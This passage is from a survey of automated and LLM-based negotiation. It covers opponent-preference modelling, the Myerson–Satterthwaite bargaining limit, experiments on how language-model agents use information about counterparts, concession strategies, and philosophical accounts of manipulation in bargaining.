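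In *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues put both kinds of model into otherwise identical programs and ran 17,920 negotiations against eight opponents. With a three-minute limit, programs without an opponent model scored an average of 0.7125. The best counting model raised this to 0.7260, but a version of Hindriks and Tykhonov's method that could handle large negotiations lowered it to 0.7077.

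The Bayesian calculations took time that the program could have used to explore offers. When the researchers removed this disadvantage, the Bayesian method did better than no model, but the best counting model still beat it. The counting models also handled one opponent that made random offers better. The Bayesian models interpreted its random choices as deliberate concessions, while the counting models correctly rated all its offers as about equally attractive to it.

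Even perfect knowledge of the opponent's preferences raised the average to only 0.7285, about 2% more than having no model. One reason is that the programs used the model only to pick the offer the opponent would like best from those that were equally good for themselves. In the largest negotiation, where good contracts were harder to find, perfect knowledge added 0.041.

### When the counterpart chooses the evidence

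Both methods assume that a counterpart's offers reflect what it wants. But if a seller plans to charge extra for whatever the buyer seems to care about most, a buyer who needs fast delivery has a reason to hide that need. The buyer can concede on delivery early, while no offer is binding, and ask for a faster date at the end as if it were a small favour.

If buyers who care most about delivery imitate the others in this way, and concede with probability 0.7 instead of 0.3, one concession raises the probability of the warranty hypothesis only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or 53%. A second raises it to 57%. The seller would need 15 concessions to become as confident as it would have been after two without the imitation.

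A seller who knows how often buyers imitate will learn little but won't be systematically misled. But a seller who still uses the old figure of 0.3 will be 88% sure after two concessions that the warranty matters most to the buyer, when the evidence justifies only 57%, and may give up fast delivery for almost nothing.

Inferring what a counterpart in a negotiation wants differs from learning a user's tastes, because the counterpart may gain from the agent's errors and chooses most of the evidence the agent sees. A person's choices on a film website may be a poor guide to what they like, but they have no reason to mislead the site, since its mistakes would bring them worse recommendations. Baarslag and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey, where they write that systems that learn a user's preferences can assume the user is at least not trying to misrepresent them. In Anthropic's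 Project Deal, employees had good reason to tell Claude what they wanted because it was going to trade for them.

If an agent misjudges how often its counterpart would bluff, each additional bluff makes it more confident in the wrong conclusion about what the counterpart wants. The agent has to consider what a counterpart with different preferences would gain by making the same offer. That gain depends partly on what the counterpart expects the agent to conclude. For example, a buyer who doesn't want a warranty has little reason to make early concessions to look like one who does if sellers ignore those concessions.

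Evidence of what someone wants is more reliable when they would lose something by faking it. The seller could offer a binding choice between a long warranty with slow delivery and a basic warranty with fast delivery. A buyer who cares most about delivery would lose by choosing the long warranty, so the choice is good evidence of what the buyer wants. A statement such as "I don't mind when it arrives" is much weaker evidence because the buyer gives up nothing by saying it. LyingAgent, which won the 2017 human-agent league on points, exploited people who believed its statements about what it wanted.

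### Private limits and lost deals

The incentive to mislead also limits what two skilled negotiators can achieve together. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a sale under these conditions:

- One seller owns a single object that cannot be divided, and there is one possible buyer.
- Each party knows what the object is worth to itself but has only a probability distribution for its worth to the other. The two values are independent, every value within each party's range is possible, and the two ranges overlap.
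- Both parties are risk-neutral, and the value of the object to them does not depend on how much money they have.
- Neither party takes part if it expects to lose by doing so, and no outsider contributes money.

They proved that under these conditions, if both parties act in their own interest, no method of bargaining can ensure that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. Their theorem covers free conversation as well as formal offers, because it applies to any bargaining method and any pair of strategies in which neither party could gain by changing only its own. For each such case, one can construct a mediator who asks both parties for their true values, produces the same results and gives neither a reason to lie, so it is enough to show that no such mediator can complete every worthwhile sale.

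A simple case shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values for an object are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If a mediator completed every worthwhile sale, a buyer with value v would get the object with probability v, the chance that the seller's value is lower. The buyer could pay less by pretending to have a slightly lower value. To make honesty worthwhile, the mediator has to let the buyer's expected gain grow with v at a rate equal to the probability of a sale. A buyer with value v must therefore expect to gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all possible buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller must also gain 1/6 on average. Together they need 1/3, but the average surplus, counting pairs with nothing to gain as zero, is only 1/6, so an outsider would have to pay the other 1/6.

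Without a subsidy, the best method completes a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. It misses about 44% of worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable ones and account for only about 16% of the possible surplus.

One way to reach this limit is for both parties to name a price at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. Suppose each party's value for a used car is equally likely to be anywhere from $12,000 to $20,000, and the car is worth $15,000 to the seller and $16,500 to the buyer. Under strategies that the economists Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out and Myerson and Satterthwaite later described, the seller asks for $16,000 and the buyer offers about $15,667, so they don't trade, although a sale would have created $1,500 of surplus. With the values used earlier, $14,000 and $20,000, they would trade at about $16,667.

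The theorem's result may not hold when its conditions aren't met. Suppose the seller's value is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and all these values are equally likely. The parties can complete every worthwhile sale by trading at a price of 2 whenever both are willing. The theorem also does not directly cover contracts with several issues, such as those that trade warranty terms against delivery terms.

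In tests of AI negotiators, an impasse is therefore not necessarily a mistake, even when a deal was possible, because both agents may have bargained as well as their information allowed. A perfect deal rate can also be a warning sign. If agents closed every worthwhile deal under the theorem's conditions, at least one of them could sometimes have done better by misrepresenting its value.

### Early tests of language models

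Language models can infer people's preferences from what they say as well as what they offer. Lin, Hale and Gratch (2023), in *Toward a Better Understanding of the Emotional Dynamics of Negotiation*, built an agent that used GPT-3.5 to find statements of preference in a person's messages. Ordinary code then ranked the items by the number of positive statements about each minus the number of negative ones, and turned the ranks into weights with Hindriks and Tykhonov's formula.

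The parts of this agent were tested on transcripts of people dividing records, lamps and a painting. In 426 statements that expressed a preference about one of the three kinds of item, GPT-3.5 was right 67% of the time. To be scored as right, it also had to recognise that the speaker had expressed no preference about the other two. The agent's accuracy in understanding offers was only 31%.

These tests measure comprehension, not strategic inference. Even an agent with perfect comprehension would have believed what people said, so three insincere compliments about the painting would have added three points to its score.

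In *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (2024), Kwon, Weiss and colleagues set out to evaluate language models more systematically, at every stage of a negotiation. The abilities they listed included inferring the partner's motives, understanding the conversation, strategic reasoning and communication. Listing these separately raised the possibility that a model could read a counterpart well and still bargain badly.

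### Accurate beliefs that did not help

In an experiment published in May 2026 as *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues told some AI agents what the other side in a negotiation wanted. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, negotiated the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in allowance, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. The researchers drew each side's preferences at random for every negotiation.

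An informed agent received a list that sorted the other side's preferences into critical, important and flexible, along with advice on how to use it. One piece of advice was never to concede anything the other side valued without getting something in return. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions. They scored each side's result on a scale from 0 (its reservation value) to 1 (its ideal contract).

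| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's average score | Seller's average score | Impasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less certain, at about 1.7 standard errors, so the safest conclusion is that the information did not help the seller. Buyers who were given such information did not clearly benefit either.

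The rise in impasses complicates the comparison. The scores may be averages over completed deals only, as they are in the study's second experiment. If so, counting each impasse as zero would show that informing only the seller left the buyer's average almost unchanged, at about 0.56, and lowered the seller's from about 0.39 to 0.31.

The researchers then checked whether the agents had understood the information. They used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs about its counterpart from the reasoning the agent wrote before each message. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the counterpart's five most important features and the right direction, such as a lower price. Informed buyers' accuracy passed 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, while informed sellers improved more slowly. In one case, an informed buyer correctly noted before the first offer that the seller wanted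 a high price, a sedan and annual servicing.

The informed agents had the answers in their prompts, so this accuracy is weaker evidence of inference than it may appear. Agents without the list had to infer the other side's preferences from the conversation, and they did better than chance but much worse than the informed agents.

### From a correct model to a better deal

To see how the agents used their beliefs, Cosentino and colleagues compared each agent's successive offers. They measured how far an agent moved towards what it thought the counterpart wanted, and whether it gained on its own priorities at the same time. For example, a seller who raises the trade-in allowance makes a concession, but can also gain by asking for a higher price in return.

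When the agents conceded to the counterpart's wishes, their average gain on their own top priorities was usually close to zero or negative. When only one side was informed, it tended to get less for its concessions than the other side did. Sellers were especially accommodating. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their way in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as those who kept it, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

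Across 123 negotiations involving a sedan, the first price that either side mentioned strongly predicted the final price, while how much price mattered to each side had little effect. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the agents anchored on the first number and made small adjustments from there.

That is plausible, but the researchers did not set the opening prices at random, so the correlation alone can't show that those prices caused the result. The agents also appear to have received their own preferences in the same three broad categories, without exact weights. An agent that knew only that price was critical could not have distinguished a very high weight from a slightly lower one. This could partly explain why the weights were only weakly related to the final price.

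The agents could use the information to find contracts that were better for the two of them together, but they were much less able to use it to secure a larger share for themselves. In the study's second experiment, the average distance from the nearest efficient contract fell from 0.084 when neither side was informed to 0.053 when both were.

### Forcing the agents to trade

If the agents were simply forgetting to ask for something in return, a reminder might help. In the second experiment, Cosentino and colleagues required both agents to write a plan before every offer. The plan had to name something to concede, something to demand, and a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that".

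The plans did not make the contracts more efficient. Among informed agents, the distance from the nearest efficient contract was 0.053 without plans and 0.058 with them. Deals moved slightly closer to the Nash solution, from a distance of 0.228 to 0.207, but the difference could be due to chance.

In one exchange, a buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered free accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade by itself, but the seller's cancelled the buyer's, and neither agent built on the other's suggestion.

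Impasses also rose from 13% to 20% when informed agents had to write plans. The researchers treat this as a substantial fall in the deal rate, but it could be ordinary variation between runs. Both experiments included the condition without information or plans, and its impasse rate was 13% in one and 5% in the other.

### A general limit or a limit of these models

Cosentino and colleagues repeated both experiments with DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model. Informing only the seller again raised the buyer's score, by 0.070, and lowered the seller's by a negligible 0.016. Sellers again conceded without getting enough in return, and written plans again did not clearly improve efficiency. Qwen3-235B is therefore not the only model that fails to benefit from the information it has.

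Other results varied by model. Buyers run by Qwen3-235B tended to withhold what they thought the seller wanted, while those run by DeepSeek-R1 were accommodating. When only the seller was informed, DeepSeek-R1's buyers also made small gains on their own priorities as they conceded, which is closer to real trading.

Qwen3-235B gave way as a seller but held back as a buyer, which is also some evidence that it could sometimes act on its beliefs. It may have learned from its training text that sellers should please customers, in which case the result would partly reflect the role. A test with a different subject, such as a dispute between business partners, could help separate the effect of the role from a difficulty in acting on beliefs.

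The instructions may have encouraged concessions too. Cosentino and colleagues told every agent that a deal was important and that any deal above its reservation value was better than none. They set that value at the worst contract the agent could accept, so almost any agreement counted as an improvement. A negotiator with a good outside alternative would have had more reason to hold out. However, the informed agents often failed to demand something in return for their concessions, even though they had explicit instructions to do so.

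Both models date from 2025, and the study included none of the leading closed models. Extra planning steps helped Claude Opus 4.5 in the job-offer exercise, which suggests that a more elaborate procedure can succeed where a one-step plan fails. But neither Zhu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues gave one side the other's preferences to test whether it could use them to its advantage, so we can't tell from their results whether newer models have the weakness that Cosentino and colleagues found.

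The lists in the car experiment were also always true, and the other agent was a copy of the same model with no instructions to deceive. Agents that concede to a counterpart's real priorities without asking for anything in return might also concede to false ones. A counterpart could then profit by inventing preferences, as LyingAgent did with people. Researchers could test this by giving some agents a false list and measuring how much they concede before they notice that the counterpart's offers don't match it.

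## Adapting offers while the talks are under way

Adaptation is a change in a negotiator's behaviour that results from new information about the counterpart or the situation. For example, a buyer who is willing to pay up to $20,000 for a used car offers $15,000, then learns that an identical car is for sale elsewhere at $16,000. The buyer should now refuse to pay more than $16,000 for the first car, and has adapted if the second car is the reason for refusing. To show that a negotiator has adapted, researchers have to compare what it did with what it would have done without the new information.

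A buyer that keeps raising its offer isn't necessarily adapting. It may be following a schedule it set beforehand, in which case it would make the same offers to a desperate seller as to one with many customers. Or it may be yielding, which means conceding whenever it meets resistance. A first refusal can be informative, because a seller with a low limit would have been more likely to accept, but a fifth identical refusal adds little. An untrained model in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) often conceded too much after meeting resistance. A negotiator that adapts can also become firmer.

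Information makes no difference unless the negotiator acts on it, which the informed agents that Cosentino and colleagues tested often failed to do.

### Concession schedules

The standard formulas come from Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, who designed them for programs that buy and sell services, such as credit checks on new customers. In their time-dependent rules, a buyer starts at an opening offer and reaches its limit at the deadline, T:

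offer(t) = opening + (limit − opening) × (t/T)^(1/b).

The number b sets the shape of the schedule. Faratin and colleagues call a buyer with b below 1 "Boulware", meaning that it holds firm until late, and one with b above 1 a "Conceder". With an opening of $10,000 and a limit of $20,000, the offers are:

| b | Half the time gone | 90% of the time gone | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $10,313 | $15,905 | $20,000 |
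| 1 | $15,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 |
| 5 | $18,706 | $19,791 | $20,000 |

The buyer accepts the seller's price once it is better than the offer the buyer would make next. The seller's behaviour can therefore end the talks, but it does not affect the buyer's offers.

A seller who recognises the rule can work out the buyer's limit from the first three offers. If the buyer has conceded twice as much after two rounds as after one, b is 1. If it has conceded 32 times as much, b is 0.2. Suppose the offers are $10,000, $11,000 and $12,000, and the seller knows that the talks last ten more rounds from the opening. The buyer will reach $20,000 in the last round, so the seller can refuse everything until then. Even an impatient seller does better by waiting. With a limit of $14,000 and a discount factor of 0.9 per round, it would gain $1,000 by accepting $15,000 in round 5. Waiting until round 10 would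 gain it $6,000, which is worth about $3,540 in round 5.

Irregular offers hide the curve. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) includes a scripted opponent that follows a Boulware schedule but reverses direction with probability 0.35 each round, which breaks any trend an opponent model might find. But if a buyer still reaches its limit at the deadline, irregular offers don't protect it from a seller who simply waits.

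Faratin and colleagues also wrote rules that respond to the situation. In one, a buyer talking to n sellers concedes a fraction e^(−n) of the distance from its opening offer to its limit. With three sellers, the buyer in the example offers about $10,500. If two drop out, it offers about $13,700. This is a simple form of adaptation, because the offer changes in response to a change in the market.

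### Copying the counterpart

A negotiator can also respond by imitating the counterpart's concessions, a method known as tit-for-tat. Faratin and colleagues suggest it for an agent under little pressure to agree, as protection against exploitation. Their rules include these three:

- **Absolute:** if the seller comes down by $1,000, the buyer goes up by $1,000, give or take a random amount that helps the two escape a deadlock.
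- **Relative:** the buyer matches the seller's proportional change. If the seller goes from $30,000 to $27,000, the buyer multiplies its own last offer by 30/27.
- **Averaged:** the buyer matches the seller's average proportional change over several rounds.

An agent can also combine rules. If a time-dependent rule gives $12,000, a copying rule gives $13,000, and the agent weights the first three times as heavily as the second, it offers $12,250. It can change the weights during the talks, for example by shifting weight from the copying rule to the time-dependent rule as the deadline approaches.

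Copying protects a buyer from a seller who never moves, but a seller can exploit it by starting high. When the buyer matches every dollar, the sum of the two positions never changes, so they meet halfway between the opening offers. Against a buyer who opens at $10,000, a seller who opens at $24,000 will sell for $17,000, and one who opens at $30,000 for $20,000. The seller loses nothing by making these concessions, because the seller never expected to get the opening price. Relative copying keeps the product of the two positions constant, so the same $30,000 opening produces a price of about $17,320. To reach $20,000, the seller would have to open at $40,000.

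*MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) describes a refinement called Nice Tit-for-Tat. The agent estimates the Nash solution, measures how far the opponent has moved towards it from its first offer, and moves the same proportion of the way itself, regardless of the concession's raw size. If the estimate is $17,000, a seller who drops from $30,000 to $23,500 has come halfway, so a buyer who opened at $10,000 goes up to $13,500. A high opening then gains the seller nothing, provided the estimate is right. The estimate depends on an opponent model, which a deceptive seller can try to distort.

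### Stubborn opponents and moving targets

*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) compared such rules in simulated talks between a freight broker and trucking companies (carriers). The broker wanted to pay as little as possible and had ten rounds to reach a deal. Each rule was tested in 21,000 negotiations against carriers that each followed one of five scripts. "Hardliner" carriers barely moved and left after round 8 unless the broker had moved most of the way to their price. "Anchoring" carriers opened near the top of the range, then made one large concession followed by very small ones.

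| Broker's rule | Deals with hardliners | Deals with anchoring carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow schedule (b = 0.6) | 0% | 29.9% |
| Fast schedule (b = 2) | 10.8% | 50.8% |
| Tit-for-tat with occasional extra concessions | 26.1% | 6.5% |

The copying broker did badly with anchoring carriers because it answered their tiny concessions with tiny ones of its own until time ran out. It also lost money to carriers that stalled, keeping only 61% of the price range when they hardly moved until after round 7, compared with 85% with cooperative carriers.

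An agent could instead classify its opponent before choosing a response. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes an agent that estimates how its opponent concedes. Near the deadline, the agent lowers its demands for opponents that concede late but not for those that never concede. The paper argues that, over a whole tournament, an impasse hurts a hardliner more than it hurts the agent. This approach may not suit a principal who needs one particular deal.

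Nguyen and colleagues also moved the broker's target price during each negotiation, by 5% to 40% at a random point between rounds 2 and 7. Brokers on fixed schedules recalculated their offers from the new target and sometimes offered less than they had the round before. For example, a broker with b = 1 that opens at $1,800 and aims for $2,100 offers $1,950 in round 5. If its target then falls to $1,900, it offers $1,860 in round 6, and a carrier could reasonably take the lower offer as bad faith.

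Under the researchers' own rule, the broker never retracts an offer. When the new target is below its last offer, it repeats that offer. Only 29.7% of the talks in which this happened ended in a deal, compared with 65.1% overall, so the ban on retracting offers limited how far the broker could adapt.

The researchers also let a language model, GPT-OSS 20B, set the broker's prices freely. It made deals with 32.9% of hardliners, compared with 4.4% for their rule in the same experiment, but it retracted offers 2.64 times per negotiation. They had prompted it to concede more aggressively as the deadline approached and warned it that losing a load cost more than paying a little extra. Its success with hardliners could therefore equally reflect following those instructions or adapting to its opponents. Overall, the two brokers did about equally well, each keeping an average of about 44% or 45%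 of the price range when an impasse is counted as zero.

### Behaviour close to economic theory

The first of three studies on whether language models respond to bargaining conditions had favourable results. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra negotiate the price of one item. Before each message, the agent wrote a strategy hidden from its counterpart. It could then make an offer, accept, reject or leave.

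In the first experiment, neither side knew the other's limit. The researchers tried 100 combinations of limits between $1,000 and $1,900 and ran ten negotiations for each. The agents made a deal in about 92% of the negotiations where both could gain and in about 5% of those where no price suited both. On average, the agreed prices differed from an even split by no more than 8.7% of the surplus.

In the second experiment, both sides knew both limits, as in Rubinstein's model of alternating offers. The seller always went first. It took about 78% of the surplus when the prompts told both agents that they were busy and wanted a quick deal, and about 63% when the prompts told them to be patient. By Rubinstein's formula, these shares imply discount factors of about 0.28 and 0.59. The seller's share moved in the direction the model predicts, since going first should matter less when both sides are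 patient. In a third condition, both agents were in a hurry but only the buyer knew both limits, and the seller's advantage disappeared.

The results match the theory less closely than it may seem. Deng and colleagues didn't give the agents a discount factor but calculated one from the results, and any steady split that favours the seller corresponds to some discount factor. The stronger evidence is that the seller's share stayed roughly constant as the surplus grew, as the theory requires, although this held only when the buyer's limit was at least twice the seller's. A discount factor of 0.59 is also very low for an agent instructed to be patient.

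The published transcripts show how much an agent's behaviour can vary by chance. Three of them begin with the same six moves, the last of which is a buyer's offer of $1,050 to a seller whose limit is $1,000. The seller then asked for $1,200 in two of them and $1,400 in the other, and only one of the three negotiations ended in a deal.

### Models that ignored their bargaining power

The second study, *LLM Rationalis?*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. It used the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000, where the seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Four small OpenAI models each negotiated against a copy of themselves 100 times, and the researchers compared them with people from an earlier experiment.

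They fitted an S-shaped curve to each negotiator's offers:

offer = d + s × tanh(ax − c),

where x is the round, d is the anchor around which the offers move, s is half the total movement, and a and c set its speed and timing. Unlike Faratin's formula, this curve can describe someone who holds firm, concedes and then holds firm again. The human anchors were close to $230,000, the middle of the bargaining range. Every model's buyer had an anchor of $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept.

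The researchers then rewrote the prompts to make one side stronger or weaker. A strong seller was in no hurry and had other interested buyers, while a weak seller needed to sell during a recession. A strong buyer wanted an investment and had seen similar houses, while a weak buyer had a growing family and no other options. When the prompts also described the house and recent sales nearby, the median prices, in thousands of dollars, were:

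| Scenario | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, and a weak buyer should pay more than a strong one. Of the eight comparisons in the table, only GPT-4.1-mini's results for buyers fit this pattern. Five show no difference, and both of o4-mini's show the reverse. GPT-4.1-nano held its offers more rigidly when it was strong, but when the researchers removed the details about the house and the market, it was more rigid when it was weak.

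These results have other possible explanations. The prompts for strong and weak buyers give $225,000 as the buyer's target price, so a buyer anchored there may have been following instructions. The prompts also left both sides' limits unchanged. The strong buyer's other houses cost about the same as this one, so under Rubinstein's model those alternatives need not have lowered the price. But the differences in urgency should have affected it.

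The human data cover only the original scenario, in which neither side had extra power. The study therefore can't show that people would have adapted where the models did not.

### Nine models with announced patience

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* provides a stricter test because the researchers set the discount factors and calculated what rational agents would do. A seller and a buyer alternated offers on the quantity and total price of a supply order for up to ten rounds. The buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, while the seller knew only that each was equally likely. Each side knew the other's discount factor. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in 9,840 negotiations. The main experiment, in which each model negotiated with itself, had 2,160.

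The more patient side did better, as theory predicts, but all nine models split the surplus more equally than the theory implies. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, the buyer should have received about 13% of the surplus but received 40%. With the discount factors swapped, the buyer should have received about 91% but received 71%.

The experimental conditions explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, or about 14% of the total. Its average effect was clear, but it was a poor predictor of how any single negotiation would turn out.

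The models were also slow to use what they could learn from each other. Rational agents would have agreed after an average of 1.25 rounds, but the models took 2.98. In theory, a seller who goes first should make an offer that a high-demand buyer will accept and a low-demand buyer will refuse, so that the reply reveals the buyer's type. Models acting as sellers instead opened with an average offer of 60.5 units, close to the average demand of 60.

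High-demand buyers sometimes pretended to have low demand to get a better price. In theory, impatient buyers should do this most, but the models did it least when the buyer was impatient.

### Why the results differ

Differences in how the studies presented the information may explain much of the disagreement. In the supply-chain study, patience was a number in a payoff formula, so an agent could calculate how much a delay would reduce its payoff. In the house sale, the agents had to work out what a recession or a new baby meant for the price. Deng and colleagues also described urgency in words, but they told the agent that it wanted a quick deal even at a slightly worse price.

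The two studies also use different standards of success. Deng and colleagues chose the discount factor that best fitted their results, whereas the supply-chain researchers fixed it in advance. A model that responds to patience but splits the surplus too evenly could therefore pass the first test but fail the second.

The models may also account for part of the difference. *LLM Rationalis?* tested only small ones, so it only weakly supports its claim that better models don't negotiate better. Both that study and the supply-chain study used GPT-4o-mini, so researchers could give it both kinds of prompt to separate the effect of the wording from that of the model.

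All three studies set the balance of power or the discount factors before the talks began. They show whether a model bargains differently under different instructions. A model must be able to do this to adapt, but that doesn't show it will change its approach in response to something that happens during the talks.

There is less evidence on how models adapt during the talks. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports that models negotiating against a real clock often failed to track the time. Telling them how much remained changed the outcomes, so they could evidently use the information.

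*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) examined how LLM agents changed their bids after the other side dismissed them. In talks that later broke down, they raised their bids 71% of the time and lowered them 23% of the time. In talks that ended in agreement, the figures were 54% and 40%. The agents' bids were a better sign of where the talks were heading than their tone, since hostile messages were common in both groups. But the figures can't show that the dismissals caused the changes, because there is no comparison with bids made after neutral replies.

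### Changing an outside alternative midway

In *Strategic Adaptation Under Contextual Change*, Urmi and Baten (2026) recruited 100 people online and paired them as employer and job candidate. Each pair had six rounds of chat to agree on salary, bonus, stock options and vacation. Each side began with an outside alternative worth 35 points. After round 3, one randomly chosen member of each pair learned that their alternative was now worth 50 points, but the other did not know about the change.

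The scoring rules make it possible to identify a good response. Suppose the two have nearly agreed on a salary of $120,000, a 10% bonus, $20,000 in stock options and ten days of vacation. That contract is worth 45 points to the employer and 52 to the candidate. If the employer's alternative rises to 50 points, the employer should no longer accept this contract. Removing the bonus raises the employer's score to 51 and leaves the candidate with 46, still well above the candidate's alternative. The employer has to be firmer about the bonus but has no reason to become hostile or abandon the rest of the deal.

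The researchers coded each person's messages as cooperative, positional (pressing one's own demands) or neutral, and compared the rounds before and after the change. The positional share rose by 10 percentage points and the neutral share fell by 15 points, which implies that the cooperative share rose by about 5 points. People also switched less often between the three kinds of message, and their behaviour became less varied.

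People who became more positional felt worse about the negotiation and about their relationship with the other person, even after the researchers controlled for the scores. They did not reliably earn more or less. People who had been cooperative tended to shift more sharply towards positional tactics, while those who were already positional changed less.

Urmi and Baten attribute the overall shift to the new alternative, but they describe no comparison group whose alternatives stayed the same. People may become more positional in the last three rounds of any negotiation because the deadline is near. The dependence on earlier behaviour may also have a simpler explanation, since someone whose messages are already mostly positional has little room to become more so, and people who score unusually high or low at first tend to move towards the average later.

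### A test for AI negotiators

Urmi and Baten's design would suit an AI negotiator, though they did not test one, and AI agents make the missing comparison easy. Researchers can stop a negotiation after round 3, copy the conversation, and continue each copy under different conditions. In one copy the agent learns that its alternative has risen to 50, in another that it has fallen, and in a third that it is still worth 35. The third copy shows whether the interruption alone changes the agent's behaviour. Researchers can't do this with people, because a person who repeats the negotiation from round 3 remembers what happened the first time.

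An agent on a fixed schedule would make the same offers in every copy of the negotiation, while one that adapts would ask for more when its alternative to a deal improves and settle for less when it worsens. To detect yielding, researchers could add a copy in which the counterpart repeats its last refusal without giving a reason. They would need to run each copy many times because Gemini's sellers gave different answers to identical conversations.

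Zhang and colleagues used some of the necessary controls. They ran their 13 LLM agents alongside three simple programs that concede at fixed rates, which shows how much an agent can earn without adapting. They also designed a test to find out why an agent falls short. The agent negotiates once as normal, once with the correct probabilities for the counterpart's limit, urgency and style, and once with the true values. If it does badly even with the true values, its problem is choosing offers rather than reading the counterpart.

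Researchers could also test an agent by telling only its counterpart about the change. The agent can then learn of it only from the counterpart's statements or firmer offers. The counterpart could claim to have a better alternative both when it has one and when it doesn't, with and without evidence such as a written offer. An agent that concedes equally in every case is responding to the claim alone, so a counterpart could get the same concession by lying about its alternatives.

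## What counts as manipulation in a negotiation

A buyer who invents a rival offer may use the same words and win the same concession as a buyer who has one, so neither the words nor the concession shows whether the buyer manipulated the seller. That depends on the definition of manipulation, and philosophers disagree about how to define it.

### Three accounts of manipulation

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sorts most theories of manipulation into three groups. Some define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine. Few real tactics work without any thought by the target, so a more common version defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. This definition covers a dealer who parks a $40,000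 car next to a $20,000 one to make the second look cheap, but not nagging or guilt trips, which targets usually notice.

Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery. On this account, a manipulator tries to put the target into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, undeserved guilt or too much attention to something unimportant. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but rejects it. Supporters disagree about who decides what is faulty. Suppose a seller wrongly believes that a car is rare and urges the buyer to hurry. This isn't manipulation if the standard is the seller's own beliefs, but it may be if the standard is the facts.

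Nagging and emotional blackmail can work without deceiving anyone, because they make it unpleasant to refuse. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug to avoid upsetting the doctor. Most writers who discuss pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation.

In 1978 Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. A list like this doesn't explain what its items have in common. Robert Noggle has suggested that they all induce mistakes, and that people who give in to pressure act against their own better judgment. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition can cover every case.

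For studying negotiation, it is enough to define manipulation as influence that works through false beliefs, pressure or a flaw in how the target processes information, rather than through relevant reasons or real offers. The flaw may be a human bias or a weakness in how a language model handles text. Any refusal to lower a price puts some pressure on the buyer, so pressure counts as manipulation only when it makes saying no harder in a way that has nothing to do with the deal, for example by wearing the other person down.

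The definition describes how an influence works and leaves open whether it is wrong. Few people object to a footballer who fakes a pass.

### Tactics that are easily confused with manipulation

A car seller who rejects five offers in a row and truthfully threatens to sell to someone else is bargaining hard. The buyer may dislike the choice but understands it correctly. A seller who shows the buyer the car's service records is persuading honestly, because the records are a relevant reason to pay more.

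Concealment, or withholding information, can become manipulation when it is selective. For example, a seller who answers a question about a car's accidents by praising its new paint has encouraged a false belief without saying anything untrue.

Bluffing means acting as though one's position were stronger than it is. A buyer can bluff by stating a false limit or by walking to the door while intending to come back. Only the false statement is a lie in the usual sense, which means saying something one believes to be false in order to deceive. A lie does not always succeed as manipulation, since a seller who sees through it may not change the price.

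Manipulation interferes with how the target decides, whereas coercion changes the target's options. A buyer who threatens to smash the seller's windscreen makes the seller's outside alternative worse, while one who threatens to leave without a deal does not. A seller who gives in to the threat of damage may still be thinking quite clearly.

### Seven hard cases

The accounts often agree about a tactic for different reasons, and sometimes they disagree. The table applies them to the sale of a car worth $14,000 to the seller and $20,000 to the buyer.

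| Tactic | Hidden influence? | Trickery? | Pressure? | Working definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening at $40,000 | If it acts as an anchor | If it is meant to suggest a false value | No | Depends on how it works |
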